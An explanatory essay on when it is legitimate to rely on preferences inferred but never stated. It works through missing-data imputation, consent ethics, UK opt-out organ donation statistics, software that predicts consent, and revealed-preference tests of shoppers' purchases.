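# Preferences inferred but never expressed: when it is legitimate to rely on them

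## What an imputed preference is

An imputed preference is one that someone attributes to a person who was never asked about the matter and never made a choice about it. Online shops impute preferences when they suggest a book, and doctors do it when a patient arrives unconscious. Officials, economists and companies that train chatbots do it too. People have long done the same when buying birthday presents, but computers now do it for millions of people at once, often by estimating the missing entries in a very large table.

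A small table is enough to show the difficulties. Suppose a staff canteen surveys five employees about its five dishes. Four return the questionnaire, and each has rated some of the dishes from 1 (hate it) to 5 (love it). The fifth, Dev, never returns his, but one Monday he took the curry when the stew was also available.

| | Soup | Curry | Fish pie | Risotto | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | | | 4 | |
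| Ben | | 2 | 4 | | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | | | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | | took it | | | left it |
| Eva | 1 | | 4 | | 5 |

A preference table has a row for each person and a column for each option. In this one, twelve of the twenty-five cells are empty. Real tables are far emptier. The textbook chapter *Recommendation Systems* points out that the typical user of a film site rates only a tiny fraction of the films.

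The numbers are expressed preferences, which a person has stated, voted for or ranked in answer to a question. Dev's row holds a revealed preference, which an observer infers from a choice he made. At most, that choice shows that he preferred the curry to the stew, and it gives no information about the other dishes. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) consider a cautious reading on which a choice shows only that the chosen thing was at least as good as the alternative. Dev may have liked both dishes equally and taken the curry because he was standing nearer to it. Any value the canteen now writes into the twelve empty cells will be an imputed preference.

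### What to do with a blank

The canteen has to handle the cell where Ana's row meets the stew column somehow, and ignoring it is one way to do so.

It could drop Ana. Van Buuren writes in *Ad-hoc solutions*, part of a textbook on missing data, that many statistics packages by default discard every person with any missing answer. In this canteen, that would discard all five employees. It could instead drop Ana from the stew column only, so that just Ben, Chloe and Eva's answers count for the stew. Either way, the people who answered stand in for those who didn't, and if the two groups differ, the result will differ from what everyone's answers would have given. Van Buuren cites an estimate that in political science more than half of all records, on average, had something missing, so the group left out can be large.

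The system could assume that Ana doesn't care, and write in a 3. But indifference is itself an opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains it as holding two things equal in value, and someone who has never thought about the stew has no such view. Programmers sometimes write a 0 instead, which is worse. *Recommendation Systems* warns that a 0 for "did not buy" is not a rating, and that a calculation comparing rows will then treat a missing rating as closer to dislike than to liking.

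Ana's missing rating for the stew could be filled in with the average of other people's ratings. Three people gave it 5, 2 and 5, so Ana gets a 4, which nobody gave. Using averages also reduces the variation in a table. In van Buuren's worked example, which uses air-quality measurements, filling the gaps with the mean cut the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) from 33 to 28.7. In a table of tastes, the same method assigns average tastes to everyone who didn't give a rating.

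Another option is to predict Ana's rating individually. She and Chloe gave identical marks to the soup and the risotto, and Chloe gave the stew a 2, so Ana gets a 2. Matrix completion does something similar on a large scale, assuming that a few hidden factors explain the whole table. Of the four treatments, this one is the most tailored to Ana. But van Buuren calls imputing predicted values, including with modern machine learning, probably the most dangerous method he describes, because it makes the data look more regular than they are. Ana now appears to agree with Chloe about three dishes instead of two. An analyst who studies the completed table will find two people who like soup and dislike stew, even though Ana's stew rating was copied from Chloe's. The usual formulas also understate the uncertainty, because they treat guesses as answers.

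To correct this, statisticians add random noise to each prediction, which restores the natural spread and keeps the correlations from being inflated. This improves the description of a workforce, but it is a strange thing to do for Ana, because the canteen deliberately makes its best guess about her less accurate. A method can be suitable for estimating how many employees like stew and still be wrong for deciding what to serve one of them.

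### Why the cell is empty

How much error any of these treatments introduces depends on why the data are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin published the standard classification of missing data in 1976. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates its three categories with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, the lost readings are missing completely at random (MCAR), because heavy and light objects were equally likely to go unweighed. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface, and somebody recorded the surface each time, the readings are missing at random (MAR). This name is misleading because the gaps do follow a pattern, but the pattern depends only on recorded information. If the scale fails more often under heavier objects, the readings are missing not at random (MNAR), because their absence depends on what they would have been.

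Let X stand for all the values, observed and unobserved, and R for the pattern of which ones are observed. Data are missing completely at random when P(R | X) = P(R), and missing at random when P(R | X) = P(R | X_observed). When neither equation holds, they are missing not at random. Most modern methods start by assuming that data are missing at random because this lets the analyst split the probability of the data into one factor for who answers and another for what people like, then estimate the second without modeling the first.

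The middle condition is often hard to believe for preferences. Van Buuren mentions opinion surveys in which people with weaker opinions respond less often. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern among listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service in 2006. Of the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis, about 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about. The researchers then gave each listener ten randomly chosen songs to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for songs listeners had chosen to rate themselves. In roughly 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference was not simply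 due to listeners rating the random songs more harshly.

This makes the obvious check on a guess, a held-out test, unreliable. In such a test, an analyst hides some known answers from a model and sees whether the model predicts them. But the hidden answers all come from cells that people chose to fill. Marlin and colleagues point out that the measured error can therefore be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the error on the complete table. If Ana leaves blank the dishes she would never touch, a model could predict every mark she gave and still guess badly about the stew.

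*Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states that no one can tell from the table alone whether its blanks are missing at random. Checking would require the missing answers, so the argument has to rest on knowledge of why people stay silent. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out what such an argument must establish. Among other things, once the analyst takes the other variables into account, no open path may connect an answer to its own absence, whether directly or through a hidden common cause. The paper also shows that extra information about people can introduce new bias, contrary to the common advice to include everything available, so knowing more about Ana does not guarantee a better guess about her. In a Stockholm health survey on changes in sexual identity,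 the paper's analysis indicated that income should stay out of the model, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

### Accuracy and authority

Suppose the canteen's guess about Ana is a good one. "She would have said yes" can then mean that the guess is probably right, which is an epistemic claim, or that someone may act on it without asking her, which is an ethical claim. The two are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. A colleague who knows Ana's tastes perfectly still has no authority to charge a bowl of soup to her card unasked. If she tells a colleague "get me anything", that colleague has authority to choose for her, even if they come back with a stew she doesn't want.

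Medical ethics distinguishes sharply between a patient's actual consent and a prediction that she would consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a legitimacy requirement. Except in cases of severe danger to others, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body is impermissible without her consent, even if it would help her and her doctors recommend it. It remains impermissible if she agreed to it repeatedly and then changed her mind, even though her earlier agreement would be a good reason to predict that she would consent.

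Yet what a person would have agreed to sometimes seems to count. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical consent and the value(s) of autonomy*, begins with an unconscious patient whom a doctor could save. Surely she would have consented, and perhaps that is enough to make the treatment permissible. Enoch separates two concerns that the word "autonomy" covers. Nonalienation means that a person's life fits her deepest commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final say. A correct guess about the patient can help with nonalienation, but it is much harder to see how it could give her sovereignty, since she hasn't expressed a choice.

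Much also depends on how a guess is used. Recommending the soup to Ana needs less justification than ordering it for her. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, apply this to politics, where software can infer how citizens would rate statements they never saw. They would use the results to guide the public, but they warn against making them binding. Their epigraph, from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, is "Who wants to want according to a little table?" The narrator is imagining a formula that gets human wants exactly right, so he is objecting to its authority, and better data would not answer his objection.

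### Whether there is anything to be right about

An imputed preference can be accurate only if it matches a preference the person has, and it isn't obvious that they have one where the data has an empty cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone rates one thing above another. Philosophers and economists disagree about what sort of thing such an evaluation is.

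On the mental-state view, or mentalism, a preference is a state of mind that exists before anyone asks about it and that guides choices. Ana's opinion of the stew is then a fact about Ana, and the canteen's guess about it is true or false even if she is never offered it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this view by comparing preferences with electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Choices can be evidence of a preference without being all there is to it, just as broken pots give archaeologists evidence about the people who used them. What people say about themselves can be evidence too.

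Even under mentalism, a person may have no preference between some options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some of these gaps can close in only one way, as when Ana has not yet formed an opinion but already has what she needs to reach a particular one if she reflected. Other gaps could close in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. Some never close, as when a person cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If Ana's view of the stew could still go either way, the canteen has no preference to discover, and serving her the stew may create one. Some psychologists hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked, and there is evidence that answers shift with the question.

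The rival view is that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. It grew out of the economist Paul Samuelson's programme, begun in 1938, to rid economics of quantities that nobody could measure. Beck (2024) argues against the view in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* but states it fairly. To say that Ana prefers the soup to the stew is just to say that she would choose the soup in some circumstances where the stew was available. On this view, Ana has no hidden opinion for the canteen to record in the empty cell, so any entry there is a forecast that proves right or wrong when she reaches the counter.

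Past choices alone may not support such a forecast, however many of them there are. Economists typically pick a family of functions that score every option, fit one to the choices they have seen, and use it to predict the choices they have not. Chambers and colleagues show mathematically how much the prediction depends on which family they pick. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, and imagine a person who always prefers the larger. An experimenter asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of questions, there is still a preference that fits every answer but ranks 0 above 1. To exclude it, the experimenter has to assume something, for instance that more is better. That assumption is reasonable for money, but it makes little sense for things that differ in kind, such as the dishes on a canteen menu, because it would require everyone to agree on a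 single ranking.

Beliefs are another problem for the choice-pattern view. Beck borrows the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred Sam's preferences from that choice alone would serve Sam more wasabi. Defenders of the view reply that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that defining preferences by choices removes a risky step of inference. Beck answers that a shorter inference is of little use if it leaves out beliefs that the forecast depends on.

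People also have preferences about things nobody can choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of preferring that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. A mentalist can easily account for this preference. A defender of the choice-pattern view can count a survey reply as behaviour, but then an imputed preference about hurricanes is only a guess at what someone would say. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both views and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and that very different mechanisms can produce. On his view, Ana's taste for stew would be something like the solubility of sugar, which a dry lump has even though only water reveals it.

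### Four questions

Four questions apply whenever someone relies on a preference that a person never expressed, whether in organ donation or in training a chatbot. How does the guesser make the guess, and from whose answers? How could anyone find out that the guess is wrong without the person's own answer? Which people does the guesser misjudge, and are they the same people each time? May the guess be used only to suggest, or also to decide, and can the person overrule it?

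## Organ donors who left no instructions

Opt-out organ donation fills the empty cells in a preference table in the simplest way, by writing the same answer in all of them. Under an opt-out law, officials treat adults who die without stating a decision as if they had agreed to donate their organs. This is usually called presumed consent. The guess uses no information about the individual, not even the kind of comparison that gave Ana her 2 for the stew, so someone who never thought about donation gets the same answer as someone who meant to refuse but never found the form.

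An opt-in law also assumes an answer for people who left no instructions, which is that they would refuse to donate. *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* (Gill, 2004) describes the American opt-in system as one that assumes people do not want to donate. Someone must decide what happens to the body of a person who left no instructions, so a government cannot avoid the problem by refusing to guess what that person wanted.

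### How England's law works

Wales adopted an opt-out law in 2015, followed by England on 20 May 2020, Scotland in 2021 and Northern Ireland in 2023, according to *Opt out legislation reports* from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the donor register. The English rule covers people aged 18 or over who had lived in the country for more than 12 months and were ordinarily resident there. They must also have had the mental capacity to understand what the law calls deemed consent for a significant period before death. The rule does not apply to anyone who had expressed a decision, even if only aloud, or had appointed a representative to decide.

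Families still have a large say, which is why McLaughlin (2024), in an evaluation of the law, calls the system a "soft" opt-out. Under the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019, a close relative can rebut the presumption with information that would convince a reasonable person that the deceased would not have consented. The relative's own wishes are not part of this test, but in practice the family's role is wider. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) states that donation under deemed consent can go ahead only with the family's support.

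The difference between a stated wish and a presumed one shows in how families respond. These are the English figures for April 2024 to March 2025, from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025):

| What the patient had decided | Conversations with families | Donation supported |
|---|---|---|
| To donate | 1,109 | 86.6% |
| Nothing, so the law deemed consent | 872 | 46.3% |
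| Not to donate | 256 | 0% |
| Nothing, and deemed consent did not apply (children, for example) | 264 | 38.3% |

The following year, families across the UK declined donation in 602 of the 1,092 cases of presumed consent. They also overruled 167 people who had said they wanted to donate.

Almost 29 million people in the UK had opted in to organ donation by August 2026. In England, the register held 22.9 million opt-ins (39.6% of the population) and 2.3 million opt-outs (4.0%) in March 2025, so more than half the population had recorded no decision.

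The law has not brought a rise in consent. The UK rate was 68% before the pandemic (NHS Blood and Transplant, *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes*, 2026), and it fell from 69% in 2020/21 to 57% in 2025/26. It is hard to tell how much the law contributed to this, because in England it took effect in the first months of Covid. The law may also have discouraged people from registering. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reports that first-time opt-ins fell by 27%, from 1 million in 2019/20 to 727,000 in 2024/25, and suggests that the new law may have made the public apathetic. It also blames the end of sign-up partnerships with GPs and the pharmacy chain Boots. If apathy is part of the explanation, some people have not registered a preference because the law presumes one, and families usually honour registered preferences.

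### Counting mistakes

Gill defends opt-out as a way of respecting the wishes of the dead, regardless of its effect on the supply of organs. If 70 of 100 people who left no instructions would have wanted to donate, an opt-in system, which takes no one's organs, goes against the wishes of 70, while an opt-out system, which takes everyone's, goes against the wishes of 30. *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent* (Zambrano 2021) states the principle as choosing the policy that frustrates the fewest wishes about donation. Opt-out makes fewer mistakes whenever more than half of the people who left no instructions would have wanted to donate.

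Opinion polls measure support among everybody, but *p* has to be the figure for people who stayed silent. Keen donors are more likely to have registered already, so the silent are not a random sample of the population. In England, about 40 people in every 100 have opted in, 4 have opted out and 56 have done neither. Suppose 70 of the 100 want to donate. Forty of them are already on the register, which leaves 30 willing donors among the 56 silent people. An opt-in rule would then misjudge the wishes of 30 silent people, and an opt-out rule would misjudge 26. This estimate is rough because the population figures include children, but it reduces Gill's comfortable margin to nearly a tie. About 79% of the whole population would have to be willing for 70% of the silent to be willing.

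Polls may also overstate people's willingness to donate. *Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death* cites American polling in which about 69% of people said they were very or somewhat likely to permit donation, but warns that what people tell pollsters about donation has always differed from what they do. It also cites another national survey, in which about 57% opposed presumed consent. If both surveys describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans were willing to donate but did not want officials to assume it, even though the assumption would have been correct.

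Even if 70% is right, an opt-out law treats all 100 people as having said yes. This is majority amplification, in which the majority's view makes up a larger share of the inferred preferences than of people's actual preferences. The 30 who would have refused are misread unless they opt out or their relatives object, which is harder for some than for others. In the survey behind *I am in favour of organ donation, but I feel you should opt-in*, NHS staff worried about people who were elderly, homeless, vulnerable or "not tech savvy", and about those who had missed the news of the change during Covid. These are staff concerns, not a measure of who was misread. The law also led one respondent, a long-standing donor, to leave the register in anger.

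Relatives are the main safeguard against a wrong guess about what the patient wanted, but they are also the main reason it is hard to learn how often the guess is wrong. A family may refuse because the patient once said no or because they cannot face the operation, and refusal rates don't show which reason applied. Families turned down donation for about 13% of the English patients who had said yes, so a refusal is poor evidence of what a silent patient wanted. A better test would be to ask a random sample of unregistered people, while they are alive, whether they want to donate, much as Marlin and colleagues gave listeners random songs to rate.

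A family veto can even increase Gill's total number of mistakes. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 silent people were willing to donate. If families approve 45 of the 100 donations, close to the recent UK rate, and all 45 donors were willing, the only mistakes are the 25 willing people whose families refused. Each unwilling donor who takes a willing one's place adds two mistakes, a wrongful removal and another wrongful refusal, so the total is 25 + 2*a*, where *a* is the number of wrongful removals. The plain presumption gets 30 wrong, so families do better only if they approve at most two wrongful removals. If they decided at random, they would make about 52 mistakes, but only 13 or 14 of those would be wrongful removals, compared with 30 under the plain presumption. If the aim is to respect the wishes of the dead, accepting more mistakes in exchange for fewer wrongful removals makes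 sense only if a wrongful removal is worse than a wrongful refusal.

### Whether the two mistakes weigh the same

Gill thinks that failing to carry out a brain-dead person's wish to donate organs is as much a failure as ignoring a wish to keep the body whole. MacKay's *Opt-out and consent* sets out the reasoning, which starts from two models of autonomy. On the non-interference model, nobody may interfere with a person's body without explicit permission. On the respect-for-wishes model, others should treat the body as its owner wanted. Gill accepts the non-interference model for competent people but finds it absurd for the brain-dead, since even burying them would then require explicit permission. That leaves the respect-for-wishes model, under which both mistakes are failures to treat the body as its owner wanted.

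MacKay agrees that non-interference cannot settle what to do with a brain-dead patient, but objects that a registration policy concerns living, competent people who can still answer a question. MacKay argues that respect for autonomy requires asking them if asking is not unreasonably burdensome, there is a real possibility that the decision will come up, and the choice is likely to matter to them. In one of MacKay's examples, a surgeon knows that a patient, Kim, may need a blood transfusion while unconscious. A fair number of people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood, and the surgeon does not know Kim's faith. Kim would probably accept blood, but the surgeon should obviously ask before the operation.

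This is a strong argument for asking. It is less useful for people who never reply, and there will be many of them however hard a government tries. MacKay thinks surgeons may remove organs without consent if the person never refused and had expressed a clear preference for donation. That rule does not cover someone who left no sign of a preference. MacKay also accepts that other considerations might justify an opt-out policy that fails to respect autonomy.

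Gill's conclusion depends on how much worse a wrongful removal is than a wrongful non-removal. If it is *w* times as bad, opt-out is better only when *p* > *w*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the person was willing to donate. With 70 willing people and 30 unwilling, this holds until *w* reaches about 2.3. With the 30 and 26 from the English register, it holds only until *w* reaches about 1.15, so opt-out is better there only if a wrongful removal is hardly worse than a wrongful non-removal.

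Wrongly removing organs and wrongly leaving them in place probably aren't equally bad for everyone. A person with a religious objection may regard removal as a desecration, while many willing donors would be only mildly sorry to learn that nobody took their kidneys. In the UK, 434 patients died on the waiting list in 2025/26, and a government may reasonably decide that their lives matter more than the risk of misjudging what the dead wanted. But that reason for removal rests on the benefit to other people, and Gill's argument was about the donor's autonomy.

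### What "presumed consent" can mean

At least four justifications are called presumed consent, and they depend on different assumptions. The first treats the presumption as evidence of a wish. The argument is that most people who left no instructions wanted to donate, so this person probably did too. Counting how often the presumption is mistaken is part of this justification. It requires a sound estimate of what silent people in particular wanted, and a probable wish must be enough to act on. The person must also have had a wish, which is doubtful if they never thought about donation.

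Tacit consent depends on what the person did. When the chair of a meeting announces that silence means acceptance, a member who stays quiet has accepted, whatever they privately think. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that failing to register an objection can be actual consent of this kind, provided the government has made clear how it will interpret silence and opting out is not unreasonably difficult. If the argument works, the person's silence was itself consent, and nobody has to infer what they wanted. Whether such an inference would be accurate also stops mattering, since people can consent to things they don't want.

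MacKay adds that people must understand that their silence counts as consent, a condition that is much harder to meet. A Eurobarometer survey cited by MacKay found that only 28% of Europeans knew their country's rules on donation and transplantation. The figures were 19% in Austria and 21% in Spain, both opt-out countries. Saunders had answered that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay replies with the case of Peter, an Austrian who saw some of the government's advertisements without taking them in. Surgeons who took Peter's organs might not be breaking the law, but that hardly shows that Peter authorised them. Saunders later suggested, in *Opt-out, mandated choice, and informed consent* (2023), that opt-out systems could write to every individual. That would help, but some people won't open their letters, so sending one doesn't show that the recipient understood the rules.

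Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to if someone had asked. It can exist without a prior wish, because a question may prompt someone to form a view for the first time. A claim that someone would have consented is incomplete unless it specifies how they would have been asked. The same person could answer differently depending on whether they had time to think, and whether they were talking to a nurse or filling in a form.

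The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection in a 1973 essay on John Rawls, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker form of an actual one. Dworkin imagines the owner of a painting who would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before discovering on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly force the owner to sell for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have agreed on Monday. By the same argument, the fact that a man would have signed a donor card does not count as his consent.

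Enoch replies that hypothetical consent can matter without being a kind of consent. It can serve nonalienation, the fit with a person's deepest commitments, but not sovereignty. This reply helps most with an unconscious patient in an emergency, whom nobody had a chance to ask. With organ donors, there were usually decades in which to ask. If a dead woman would have approved, that is a good reason to think donation fits her commitments, but it does not excuse a government that could have let her decide and did not.

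Arguments from normative consent do not depend on predicting what the deceased wanted. The philosopher David Estlund developed the idea to explain political authority, using the example of a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. If it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, refusing does not cancel the attendant's authority. Ben Saunders applied this to organs in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*. If it is wrong to withhold organs that could save others, the lack of consent may have no moral force. The argument requires both that people have a duty to donate, at least when they have no good reason to refuse, and that breaching this duty cancels the protection that the absence of consent normally gives. The second claim does not follow from the first, since it may be wrong to refuse a friend a small loan without the friend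 being entitled to take the money.

Potts, Verheijde and colleagues objected in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation* that the policy would take organs from people who should keep them and would invite totalitarianism. Saunders replied in *Normative consent and organ donation* (2011) that an explicit refusal may be binding even where a mere failure to consent is irrelevant. This protects people who opt out, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory. Estlund's passenger is bound even after refusing aloud, so Saunders needs a separate reason why a wrongful refusal should count when a wrongful silence does not. He says that an opt-out protects people with genuine reasons to refuse. Officials cannot easily examine everyone's reasons, so accepting every refusal may be the only safe way to protect those people.

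### Software that predicts consent

An opt-out law presumes the same answer for everyone because there is no record of what each person wanted. Software can guess each person's answer, and researchers have tried this with consent to the use of personal data. Norval and Henderson's *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019) reports a study that recruited 100 UK-based adults who used social media for health purposes, 67 of whom completed it. A web application showed them items from their own Facebook profiles, such as photos and location check-ins, and asked up to 100 times whether it would be appropriate to share an item with a particular audience, such as researchers or clinicians. Participants approved 53% of the 4,660 requests. The type of item, the audience and facts about the person explained little of the variation. The best predictor of a person's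 other answers was the proportion of requests they had approved in a sample of their answers. Adding it raised a standard measure of fit from 0.06 to 0.29.

Norval and Henderson considered it worse to share data that someone wanted to keep private than to withhold data from a researcher unnecessarily. They therefore made their model require a higher probability of approval before sharing anything. In a test on 12 people whose answers had not been used to build it, the cautious model withheld 97% of the items that people wanted withheld, but released only 33% of those they were happy to share. In an earlier comparison on a different group, the same method was right 77% of the time at the ordinary threshold and 70% at the cautious one. They accepted more mistakes in total to have fewer of the worse kind, which Gill's rule would forbid.

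A model can score well even if the people whose data it releases are unrepresentative. A simpler model that used only past approval rates correctly released 57% of the shareable data and wrongly released about 7% of the rest. It did this by releasing everything from a very small number of participants who had approved more than about 95% of requests, and nothing from anyone else. A health study that relied on it would include only people who were unusually willing to share their data.

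The experiment also tested a kind of tacit consent, since some researchers treat anything publicly visible online as free to use. Participants judged 41% of requests to share albums and notes they had made public inappropriate. For requests to share them with researchers, the figure was 36%. Making something public was therefore weak evidence of agreeing to its use in research.

Norval and Henderson put great weight on whether the person agreed to the prediction beforehand. They imagine a research databank whose members answer a few sample questions and then authorise software to decide later requests, with full oversight. An individual decision may be wrong, but the member has authorised the software to decide, as Ana authorised a colleague to choose when she said to get her anything. If a researcher collects a stranger's data on a prediction that the stranger would join the databank, the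 stranger has authorised nothing, and the researcher still has the same ethical duties, along with any duties under data-protection law. Norval and Henderson conclude that nobody should predict consent without the person's prior knowledge and informed permission. They add that software can ask the person to confirm a prediction.

People click through cookie banners without reading them. In *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) argue that constantly asking users for consent produces automatic answers that don't capture what they want. Their system for smart speakers predicts a user's view of a data transfer by averaging the views of similar users, on a scale from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). With one pair of cut-offs they describe, the system prohibits the transfer if the prediction is −0.25 or below and permits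 it if the prediction is 0.25 or above. For predictions in between, it sets no rule, and the device can ask for consent instead.

In a test on survey data from 1,737 people who had rated the acceptability of various transfers from 1 to 5, the predictions missed the real answers by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 for using everyone's average. In a separate study, 47 people rated the resulting rules as more appropriate than random ones, but the improvement was only 24% of the gap between the random rules and a perfect score. That study included only predictions clear enough to produce a rule, so it gives no evidence about the cases in which the device would have asked.

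The cut-offs its designers choose determine how often such a device asks. Serramia and colleagues suggest adjusting them according to the confidence of the prediction. At full confidence, their example formula permits a transfer at 0.33 or above and forbids one at −0.67 or below, so the device would share the data at 0.4 but ask at −0.4. If leaks are the worse mistake, permitting a transfer should require a stronger prediction than forbidding one.

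## Shoppers: what past purchases reveal about choices never made

The smart-speaker system fills in one person's answers from the answers of similar people. Economists have an older method that uses only the shopper's own data. From what a shopper bought and the prices at the time, they forecast what the same shopper would buy at prices the shopper has never faced. The purchases are revealed preferences, and the forecast is an imputed preference. Shops need these forecasts to set prices, and governments need them to estimate how a tax would change what people buy and how much worse off they would be.

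### From Samuelson to Varian

In a 1938 paper, Samuelson replaced utility with a rule about purchases, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she must not buy B on another day when she can afford A. If she does, no fixed ranking explains her choices.

The weak axiom misses contradictions that run through three or more baskets. A shopper might pick A over B, B over C and C over A without contradicting herself about any single pair. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of any length. As Beck explains, this made the theory of choices equivalent, for analysing demand, to the theory of ranked preferences that Samuelson had wanted to replace. The programme had begun to produce tools for calculating utility, which it was originally meant to eliminate.

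Real data are always a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test one. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, set out the modern version. Write *p*ᵢ for the prices on a shopper's *i*-th trip and *x*ᵢ for the basket she bought, so that *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ is what basket *j* would have cost on trip *i*. Basket *i* is directly revealed preferred to basket *j* if *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ ≤ *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, because she could have afforded *j* and took *i*. The consistency condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference or GARP, is:

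If a chain of these comparisons leads from *x*ᵢ to *x*ⱼ, then *p*ⱼ·*x*ᵢ ≥ *p*ⱼ·*x*ⱼ.

If a shopper's choices rank basket *i* at least as high as basket *j*, she must never have bought *j* on a day when *i* cost less than *j*. On such a day, she could have bought *i* and had money left to buy more.

By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy this condition exactly when some well-behaved utility function (a continuous score on which more is better) would have produced them. To find one, a computer searches for a score *U* for each basket and a positive number λ for each trip (the value of an extra pound that day) such that *U*ᵢ ≤ *U*ⱼ + λⱼ*p*ⱼ·(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) for every pair. This means that basket *i*'s score can exceed basket *j*'s by at most the value, on trip *j*, of the extra money basket *i* would have cost that day.

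If one set of scores fits a shopper's purchases, so do many others. Recovering a preference from finitely many purchases therefore means finding all the rankings that fit and keeping what they agree on. We can infer that the shopper prefers one basket to another only if every one of these rankings puts it higher. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases, recover preferences and forecast demand in this way without assuming any particular formula for the shopper's tastes.

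### One forecast

Ruth buys apples and pears by weight. Last week both cost £1 a kilo, she had £4, and she bought 3 kilos of apples and 1 of pears. This week apples cost £2, pears still cost £1, and she has £7. How many kilos of apples will she buy?

If she buys *a* kilos of apples, she has 7 − 2*a* pounds left, which buys 7 − 2*a* kilos of pears. She can buy up to 3.5 kilos of apples. Last week's basket would now cost 2 × 3 + 1 = £7, so she can still just afford it. Whatever she buys this week, she will have chosen it over last week's basket.

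At last week's prices, this week's basket would have cost *a* + (7 − 2*a*) = 7 − *a* pounds, which is less than £4 if *a* is more than 3. Ruth could then have bought this week's basket last week with money to spare, but she chose 3 kilos of apples and 1 of pears. Her choice last week would rank the old basket strictly above the new one, and her choice this week would rank the new one at least as high as the old. That would violate GARP, so she will not buy more than 3 kilos of apples.

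The test rules out only the last half-kilo of the 3.5 kilos of apples she might buy, which is one seventh of her new budget line. She may come home with 3 kilos of apples, or with 7 kilos of pears and no apples.

A shop that wants a single number has to assume more about her. Each of these assumptions fits last week's purchase perfectly:

| Assumption about Ruth | Apples this week | Pears this week |
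|---|---|---|
| She wants three kilos of apples with every kilo of pears | 3 kg | 1 kg |
| She spends three quarters of her fruit money on apples | 2.625 kg | 1.75 kg |
| She likes a kilo of either fruit equally | 0 kg | 7 kg |

More purchases can narrow the range. Suppose that in a third week apples cost £3 and pears £1, and Ruth spent £8 on 2 kilos of each. Any basket on this week's line with 1 kilo of apples or less would have cost no more than £8 then, so she could have bought it but didn't. Buying it now would contradict that choice, because the basket she chose then would cost only £6 this week, and she could afford it with money left over. She must therefore buy more than 1 kilo of apples and no more than 3, which is four sevenths of the line. The first and last assumptions in the table no longer fit, but the middle one does, and so do countless others that give different answers within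 the range.

Even these bounds assume that more is better, so that Ruth would always like a little more fruit. Someone who doesn't care what she eats could buy anything without contradicting herself. Chambers and colleagues show that when more is better, and an experimenter offers choices between pairs that cover the options densely enough, the estimates converge on the person's true preferences. This is encouraging for goods like fruit sold by weight, but the result requires unlimited data, and Ruth will make only a limited number of choices.

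### What a consistency test can catch

With GARP, an economist can find an error without asking the person, which isn't possible with most guesses about preferences. If Ruth buys 3.5 kilos of apples, no single fixed ranking can explain both weeks. Her tastes may have changed, or she may have had guests or picked up the wrong bag. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that something in the model is wrong.

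In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the meat and vegetable purchases of 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China over 24 months. Only 15.5% were fully consistent, but the violations were mostly small. On average, one would have to shrink a shopper's budgets by about 5% to make the contradictions disappear, so a fixed ranking plus a little waste could account for a typical customer's purchases.

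Purchases can look consistent because of habit, such as always spending more on meat. To test for this, Chen and colleagues took each customer's monthly split between meat and vegetables and shuffled it among the months, which preserves habits but removes any response to prices. Only about 23% of customers were significantly more consistent than their own shuffled records, compared with 77% in a laboratory-style task where the same people divided tokens between two risky accounts. Consistency in the shop also did not predict consistency in the task, as the correlation was close to zero. A good score in one setting therefore does not justify trusting guesses about the same person in another.

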